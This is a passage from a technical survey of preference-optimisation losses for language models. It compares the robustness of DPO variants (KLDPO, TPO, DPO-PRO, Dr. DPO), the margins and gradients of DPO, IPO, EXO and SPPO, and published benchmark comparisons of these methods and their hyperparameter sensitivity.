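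A second test used ArmoRM, a reward model that scores 19 qualities of a response separately. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on an equal mixture of two qualities and evaluated it on five, three of which were not used in training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five. In these two tests, the preferences changed between training and evaluation, although they came from automatic scores rather than people.

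They also trained models on overall ArmoRM scores and ran version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which includes IFEval and tests of mathematics (MATH) and multi-step reasoning (MuSR). On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, KLDPO's lead over DPO was enormous in mathematics. But the DPO baseline looks damaged. When Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, trained the same base model with ordinary DPO on different prompts, it scored about as well as KLDPO had:

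| Training | IFEval (%) | MATH (%) | MuSR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Xu and colleagues | 62 | 3 | 44 |
| KLDPO, τ = 0.01 | 75 | 22 | 36 |
| DPO, Jian and Yang | 75.4 | 19.5 | 38.0 |

KLDPO may have avoided harm that DPO caused in this set-up, but the benchmark scores are little evidence of how it would perform with changed annotators.

### Separate radii for groups, prompts and preferences

A single radius for all the data lets the adversary put all of its allowed shift into whichever change increases the loss most, even an implausible one. Jian and Yang's method, TPO, divides the data into groups and sets separate limits on how much the adversary can change the mix of groups, the prompts within each group and the labels on each pair. The adversary cannot change the responses.

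For labels, the adversary may flip a share ρ_S of them. Flipping a pair's label changes its loss from −log σ(βh) to −log σ(−βh), a difference of exactly βh. This raises the loss only if the margin is positive, so the worst case is

L = −log σ(βh) + ρ_S · max(0, βh)

For positive margins, this is DPO with smoothed labels, as in the section on EXO, with ρ_S in place of ε. Unlike KLDPO's, the target for βh is therefore finite. It is 2.94 at ρ_S = 0.05 and zero once ρ_S reaches one half.

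TPO alters each prompt by taking a step of gradient ascent on the loss in its embeddings, then trains on the altered prompt. It also moves weight towards the groups with the highest loss. If two groups make up 80 and 20 per cent of the data and the radius is 0.1, the weights can change to 70 and 30 per cent at most.

Jian and Yang built a benchmark from the same emotion data to test all three. They sorted the examples into six clusters, which each made up 3 to 40 per cent of the training data but had equal shares of the shifted test. They replaced at most one word per prompt with a synonym, and they changed the weight on anger from 0.2 to 0.8. The table shows the percentage of test pairs that each policy ranked correctly, averaged over three seeds.

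| Loss | Qwen2.5-0.5B, no shift | Qwen2.5-0.5B, all shifts | Llama-3.2-1B, no shift | Llama-3.2-1B, all shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9 | 82.6 | 88.8 | 87.4 |
| WDPO | 84.9 | 84.2 | 87.5 | 86.7 |
| TPO | 87.0 | 85.3 | 90.6 | 88.3 |

In the worst cluster under all shifts, TPO was more accurate than DPO, scoring 79.9 per cent against 76.4 on Qwen and 83.2 against 82.6 on Llama.

These shifts were mild, since DPO lost only 4.3 points on Qwen and 1.3 on Llama. It is also unclear how much of TPO's gain comes from robustness. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, TPO beat DPO by 0.1 points without a shift and by an average of 2.6 with one, as a more robust method should. On Llama-3.2-3B, the gains were 5.3 and 5.2 points, so TPO was the better training method there whether or not there was a shift.

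The three components also do not correspond neatly to the three shifts. When only the preferences changed, Qwen scored 85.0 per cent with the prompt component alone and 83.3 per cent with the label component alone. Perturbing the prompts seems to act as a general regulariser. All these figures are preference accuracies, which, as earlier sections showed, are a poor guide to the quality of a policy's outputs.

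### Choosing the radius

The developer has to guess the radius because no dataset shows how different future users will be. Jian and Yang chose theirs using validation data without any shift, and found that the label radius mattered most and that large values reduced accuracy.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, show the drawbacks of too much caution. They argue that developers control the prompts and responses, and that only the labels are persistently unreliable. Their method, DPO-PRO, estimates the share q of annotators who prefer a response, then trains on the worst-case share within a chi-squared distance ρ of q. This worst-case share lies √(ρq(1 − q)) away from q. At q = 0.8 and ρ = 0.1, a policy that already favours the better response trains on a share of 0.67, and the best value of βh falls from 1.39 to 0.72. With a single label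 per pair, q is 0 or 1, so the adjustment is zero and the method reduces to DPO.

They trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback and reversed the preferences with varying probability. A reward model compared the policy's responses with the chosen ones in the dataset, giving these win rates in per cent:

| Method | No reversals | 30% reversed | 60% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
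| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

The larger radius helped only in the last column, where most of the preference signal is wrong and a method that learns less from it has an advantage. On clean data, the larger radius scored 2.6 points lower than DPO.

With clean labels, DPO-PRO trailed DPO by far more in a second task, in which Llama-3-8B wrote reward functions for allocating health workers' phone calls to mothers. DPO won 55.0 per cent of comparisons and DPO-PRO 35.3. With 30 per cent of labels reversed, DPO won 45.0 per cent and DPO-PRO 63.9. There is no obvious reason for noise to nearly double DPO-PRO's win rate, so chance probably explains part of both gaps.

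### Minority preferences and wrong labels

A pair can have a high loss because it records a preference that is rare in the data or because someone labelled it wrongly, and the loss alone doesn't show which. KLDPO gives high-loss pairs more weight in either case, so if the third pair in the earlier example is mislabelled, it still gets 73 per cent of the weight at λ = 1.

Dr. DPO, from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, makes the opposite bet. Its loss is

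L = −β' log E[exp(log σ(βh)/β')]

The formula comes from maximising the log-likelihood over nearby data, which selects the most favourable distribution, although Wu and colleagues present the method as protection against the worst case. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each pair's weight as proportional to σ(βh) raised to the power 1/β', so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly count for more. In the three-pair example at β' = 1, the weights are 0.59, 0.33 and 0.08. The term "distributionally robust" is therefore used for two methods that reweight the same data in opposite directions.

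Dr. DPO has had mixed results against DPO. In Kim and colleagues' UltraFeedback test, with 30 per cent of preferences reversed, it won 29.1 per cent of comparisons, slightly more than DPO. Under Jian and Yang's combined shift, it ranked 1.3 and 1.9 points fewer pairs correctly than DPO on the two models. However, in their Open LLM Leaderboard results for Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. DPO had the highest average of the four methods, at 29.0 per cent, compared with 28.8 for TPO, 28.3 for DPO and 28.0 for WDPO.

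For random mistakes, an ordinary loss may be enough. The guarantee from Im and Li of few errors on new pairs, described in an earlier section, holds while the share of flipped labels ε is below

½ − a term of order ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N/N)

for N pairs, where γ measures how tightly the model's internal representations cluster. The theorem also requires the clusters for the two kinds of prompt to point in sufficiently different directions. When clustering is weak, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), so going from 10 to 40 per cent flipped labels requires about 16 times as many.

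How well the classes separate depends on the model as well as the data. In Im and Li's tests on two sets of statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was best at separating the classes and tolerating noise, while Llama-3.2-3B was worst at both. They suggest measuring separation before training and using a noise-aware loss such as Dr. DPO only when separation is poor.

Their guarantee assumes that flips are independent of the prompt, so the correct label is still the more likely one for every prompt. Annotators from a different population disagree systematically with the original annotators on particular prompts. On those prompts, training on more of the original labels only makes the policy more likely to give the answer the original annotators preferred.

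## The four losses compared on one pair and in shared tests

The DPO, IPO, EXO and SPPO losses can all be computed for a labelled pair from the same two log-ratios, u_w and u_l. Their papers use different symbols and scales for regularisation strength, so the same value can regularise very differently from one loss to another.

### One notation

With h = u_w − u_l and p = σ(βh), the losses for one pair are

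- DPO: −log σ(βh)
- IPO: (h − 1/(2τ))²
- EXO: p · log(p/(1 − ε)) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/ε)
- SPPO: (u_w − η/2)² + (u_l + η/2)²

The last line is SPPO's form for a single pair with a hard label. The other three losses contain only the margin h.

SPPO's target margin is 1/β, because its η corresponds to 1/β. IPO has the same target if τ = β/2. Wu and colleagues use this conversion when they compare the two losses, multiplying every log-ratio by β so that both targets become 1. EXO's target is 6.9/β at ε = 0.001, so its β must be 6.9 times as large to match. DPO has no finite target when all the labels agree.

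The table compares the losses at β = 0.1, τ = 0.05, η = 10 and ε = 0.001. "Push" is how strongly gradient descent widens the margin.

| | DPO | IPO | EXO | SPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target margin, unanimous labels | none | 10 | 69 | 10 |
| Best margin, 80% of labels agree | 13.9 | 6 | 41 | 6 |
| Fixes each log-ratio? | no | no | no | yes, at +5 and −5 |
| Push at h = −100, relative to h = 0 | 2 times | 11 times | 1/2,200 | 11 times, if both log-ratios moved equally |
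| Data assumed in the derivation | labelled pairs | labelled pairs, with both responses drawn independently from one source | samples from the reference model, with rewards | fresh samples every round, with win rates |
| Role of the reference | fixed offset for each pair | fixed offset for each pair | fixed offset, and source of the samples | previous round's policy, which anchors each log-ratio |

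At the same β, EXO allows a margin nearly seven times as wide as IPO's. On pairs that the policy gets badly wrong, IPO and SPPO have the largest gradients, and EXO's gradient is close to zero.

### One pair worked through

Suppose training has lowered the chosen response's log-probability by 2 nats and the rejected one's by 6. The chosen response now has 14 per cent of its reference probability and the rejected one 0.25 per cent. The margin has moved in the right direction, to 4, but both responses have lost probability, as in likelihood displacement. With u_w = −2, u_l = −6 and the settings above, the losses are

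- DPO: −log σ(0.4) = 0.51
- IPO: (4 − 10)² = 36
- EXO: 0.599 · log(0.599/0.999) + 0.401 · log(0.401/0.001) = 2.10
- SPPO: (−2 − 5)² + (−6 + 5)² = 49 + 1 = 50

Gradient descent moves each log-ratio in the direction opposite to its derivative, so a negative derivative means that the response gains probability.

| Loss | Derivative for u_w | Derivative for u_l | Push on the chosen response, relative to the start of training |
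|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.040 | +0.040 | 80% |
| IPO | −12 | +12 | 60% |
| EXO | −0.156 | +0.156 | 91% |
| SPPO | −14 | −2 | 140% |

The raw sizes of these derivatives are a poor basis for comparing the losses. For example, writing the IPO loss as (βh − 1)² divides the loss and its derivatives by 100 without changing the optimum. Most developers also train with Adam or a similar optimiser, which scales each step by the size of recent gradients and so largely cancels a constant factor. The last column avoids this problem by comparing each loss with itself.

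DPO's push has weakened a little because the margin now favours the chosen response. IPO's push has fallen to 60% of its initial strength because the margin is now 6 nats from its target, down from 10. EXO's push has barely changed because the margin is still far from its target of 69 nats. SPPO's push has grown because the chosen response is now 7 nats below its target of +5, compared with 5 nats below at the start.

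SPPO is also the only one of the four losses that raises the rejected response's log-ratio, which has fallen 1 nat below SPPO's target of −5. If the two log-ratios could move freely and this were the only pair, SPPO would bring the chosen response's to +5 and the rejected response's to −5. IPO changes them by equal and opposite amounts, so their sum would stay at −8 and they would stop at +1 and −9. EXO would stop at about +30.5 and −38.5, and DPO would keep pushing them apart without limit.

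In a real model, shared parameters often move both log-ratios together. Raising both by 4, to +2 and −2, leaves the DPO, IPO and EXO losses unchanged but cuts the SPPO loss from 50 to 18.

This advantage nearly disappears at η = 1,000, the value Wu and colleagues used (see the section on SPPO). The derivatives for the same pair are then −1,004 and +988.

### When two objectives are the same

Two losses on the margin train a model in the same way if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, and the learning rate accounts for the difference in scale. The two forms of IPO above meet this condition. Losses can also be equivalent in a weaker sense, by having the same optimum. For a pair that shares no responses with other pairs, EXO at β = 0.1 and IPO at τ = 0.0072 have the same best margin whatever share of annotators agrees. Their gradients still differ greatly when the policy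 is badly wrong, so short training runs could produce different policies.

Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, proposes an algorithm called Opal that checks for equivalence automatically. It describes a loss as a series of operations on the margin: adding a term for each response, multiplying by a weight, and applying a function such as the logistic. Opal can reduce a loss to a standard form if it meets three conditions:

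- The margin is a difference between two scores, one per response.
- The weight depends only on the prompt.
- The function always rises or always falls.

Losses with the same standard form count as equivalent. If a loss breaks a condition, Opal returns a counterexample that anyone can check.

The clearest counterexample is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the reinforcement-learning method DeepSeek used for its R1 model. GRPO samples a group of responses and measures each reward in standard deviations from the group's average. If a group contains only two responses, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, the gap between them is 2 standard deviations. Adding two worse responses, with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2, shrinks the gap to about 0.9. DPO's margin between two responses doesn't depend on which others are in the batch, so neither method can be rewritten as the other.

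Gaikwad applied Opal to 33 methods and reduced 25 of them to 14 standard forms. Ten methods, including SPPO, shared DPO's form. However, the SPPO loss that Wu and colleagues published does not have that form. In the worked example, two policies with the same margin had SPPO losses of 50 and 18, which is impossible for a loss that depends only on the margin. Gaikwad treats SPPO as a Bradley-Terry comparison between two responses, but SPPO was designed to avoid the Bradley-Terry assumption. The entry for IPO is also doubtful, because IPO's squared error falls until the margin reaches its target and then rises, which violates the third condition.

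Even where the classification is right, it is of limited use for judging drift. The group that contains DPO also includes conservative DPO, which, unlike DPO, has a finite target margin because it smooths the labels. Opal's equivalence is based on which response a method ranks higher, and two methods can agree on that while one moves the policy much further from its reference. Gaikwad notes that equivalent methods can have different gradients and converge to different parameters.

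### Preferences that no score can fit

A larger model or more data cannot remove every error in DPO. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* separates three sources of error: a network too small to represent the best scores, too few labelled pairs, and preferences that no set of scores can reproduce. The paper measures the third with triangle-curl. For three responses A, B and C, it adds the log-odds that A beats B, that B beats C and that C beats A. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, each log-odds is a difference between two rewards, so the sum is zero. Triangle-curl is the average square of this sum over random triples, and the paper proves that it is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds.

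Preferences can fail the test without forming a cycle. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, 70 per cent prefer B to C and 70 per cent prefer A to C. The ranking is consistent, but the sum of the log-odds is 0.85 + 0.85 − 0.85 = 0.85. The Bradley-Terry model would require 84 per cent to prefer A to C.

For the 70 per cent cycle in the section on DPO, the sum is 2.54. DPO's best fit treats all three responses as equal and has an average loss of 0.693, while a predictor that handled each pair separately would reach 0.611. The paper shows that DPO's excess loss is at most the sum of a term for the network and a term for the triangle-curl. A larger network shrinks only the first term. If the preferences and scores are bounded, the excess loss also has a lower bound proportional to the triangle-curl.

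IPO and EXO also express preferences through a difference between two scores, so they cannot represent such a cycle either. The bounds on the loss apply only to DPO's logistic form.

### Why equal settings are not a fair test

The choice of settings can matter more than the choice of loss. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using DPO with many combinations of β and learning rate. They rated the results on the Elo scale, which converts a gap in rating into an expected win rate. At 4 billion parameters, the best settings scored about 295 points above the worst, so the best would be expected to win 84.5 per cent of comparisons with the worst. DPO's best improvement over the supervised model was only 176 points, and the worst settings gave the model a lower rating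 than the supervised model.

Good settings did not carry over reliably between model sizes or preference datasets. Mahadik and colleagues ranked nine shared combinations at every model size by their scores on conversation benchmarks. The rankings for the two smallest models agreed with each other but correlated negatively with those for the three largest. By average score across all eleven benchmarks, the best combination at 1.7 billion parameters was the worst at 4 billion. The combination that was best on one preference dataset was the worst on UltraFeedback at 8 and 14 billion parameters.

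Validation loss did not help to find good settings, as choosing the run with the lowest loss gave a result about halfway between the best and the worst. Short trial runs were more useful. The ranking of settings after 30 per cent of training had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking. Each setting had only one training run, so some of these differences are noise, but a range of 295 points is hard to explain by noise alone. When two losses are compared at the same β and learning rate, the result may mainly reflect which loss those settings happened to suit.

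### Comparisons with separate tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight losses separately, with at least six values of β and, for most losses, three or four learning rates. The eight included DPO and IPO but not EXO or SPPO. Cal-DPO was the closest to SPPO. It adds a DPO term with β = 1 to SPPO's two squared errors, with η set to 1/β. At the best β for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.0003, the squared errors dominate and their targets are +1,667 and −1,667 nats, so Cal-DPO is in effect one round of SPPO on fixed, hard-labelled pairs.

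The table gives each loss's best result in per cent. The maths scores are averages over six benchmarks with checkable answers.

| Model and test | Supervised model | DPO | IPO | Cal-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries, win rate | 35.6 | 91.2 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 5.0 | 11.4 | 11.2 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 10.3 | 26.8 | 28.2 | 23.2 |
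| Qwen 2.5 7B, maths | 22.2 | 30.2 | 30.0 | 29.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, maths | 24.0 | 32.8 | 32.3 | 31.0 |

DPO and IPO performed almost equally in every row, and their tuned settings suggest why. On general instructions, IPO did best at τ = 0.001, which sets a target margin of 500 nats, with both Llama models and Mistral-7B. DPO's best β was between 0.003 and 0.01. At a margin of 20 nats, IPO with that target still applies 96 per cent of its initial push, and DPO at β = 0.003 applies 97 per cent. Even at 100 nats, the figures are 80 and 85 per cent. Over this range, both losses push every pair with nearly constant force, so the finite target that distinguishes IPO has little effect. The learning rate and the single pass through the data must have provided most of the restraint, as in SPPO's own experiments.

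Gorbatovski and colleagues also plotted quality against KL divergence from the reference model. On the 8-billion-parameter model, losses based on the difference between two responses' scores reached higher win rates than losses that score each response separately, though the confidence intervals overlapped. Losses that include a reference model were generally more stable across settings and less likely to lose quality, but their best results were no better than those of losses without one.

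The study's main finding was a divide between methods that use difference-based scoring (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) and methods that use separate scoring (Cal-DPO and three others). At 8 billion parameters, the difference-based methods led by an average of 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2. Each of them beat all four of the others, which would have a 1 in 70 chance of happening if the methods were ranked at random. At 3 billion parameters, the results were mixed.

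Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to limited capacity. A loss that scores responses separately also raises or lowers the average score for each prompt, which takes up capacity the model could have used to rank harder pairs. They tested this idea on tiny networks with one to eight hidden units. When they added a bias to the scores of some prompts, separate scoring did worse at intermediate sizes, and the gap closed in larger networks. Without the bias, all the losses performed equally.

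If this is right, the property that Wu and colleagues consider SPPO's main advantage is also a drawback, because holding both log-ratios in place means controlling their average as well as their difference. But the explanation fits Cal-DPO poorly. With targets of ±1,667 nats, Cal-DPO's upward and downward pushes are almost equal unless the log-ratios change by hundreds of nats, so it should behave much like DPO. Its best learning rate on the 8-billion-parameter model was the lowest one tested, so trying lower rates might have narrowed the gap. Gorbatovski and colleagues also limit their conclusion to fixed datasets, whereas SPPO generates new responses every round.

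### Twenty variants at one setting

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 variants in a single codebase. The variants include IPO, SPPO and a loss called EXO. Li describes EXO as "exponentiated gradient", so it may not be the loss of Ji and colleagues. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model five times with each variant, using pairs of the model's own answers to school maths problems.

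None of the variants was significantly better than DPO, which solved 49.8 per cent of the GSM8K test problems. SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2 per cent. Li set a very strict significance threshold because of the many comparisons, and ORPO's 4.1-point lead over DPO did not meet it, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the losses are equally good. Li also kept β at 0.1, did not tune each loss separately, and ran SPPO without fresh samples, which removes its self-play.

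A smaller comparison by Li covered several model sizes. IPO beat DPO by 52.2 to 49.1 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters, averaged over three runs, but lost by 81.4 to 83.9 per cent at 7 billion. SimPO went from the worst of the preference losses to the best, with 85.8 per cent at 7 billion. The 7-billion results are effectively single runs, because a software fault made repeated runs identical, but they still suggest that a loss chosen on a small model may not suit a large one.

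The differences were also largely confined to the task used in training. At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of five methods, including supervised fine-tuning and a form of GRPO, spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K. The range was only 0.5 points on MATH, a harder set of problems, and about the same on tests of general reasoning.

The best independent evidence on EXO is the 2025 comparison described in the EXO section, where it showed no clear advantage over DPO.

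### What open models use

DPO is still the usual choice among these losses in openly documented training recipes. Mahadik and colleagues cite Zephyr, Tulu 2 and Tülu 3 as projects that tuned DPO's settings for their own models and data. They took their main preference dataset from the Olmo team, which published it in 2025 for DPO training.

Tülu 3 recommends the length-normalised form of DPO. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used it to compare preference datasets on eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, including OLMo 2 and SmolLM models. It set β to 5 for seven of them and to 0.5 for the smallest OLMo. These research runs started from supervised checkpoints, so they indicate which recipe other researchers copy rather than how the models' developers trained the released versions.

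A β of 5 applies to an average over tokens, so for two responses of 200 tokens each, it has the same effect as a β of 5/200, or 0.025, in the original loss. That is weaker regularisation than the usual default of 0.1, and close to the values of 0.01 to 0.02 that Liu, Liu and Cohan found best for ordinary DPO.
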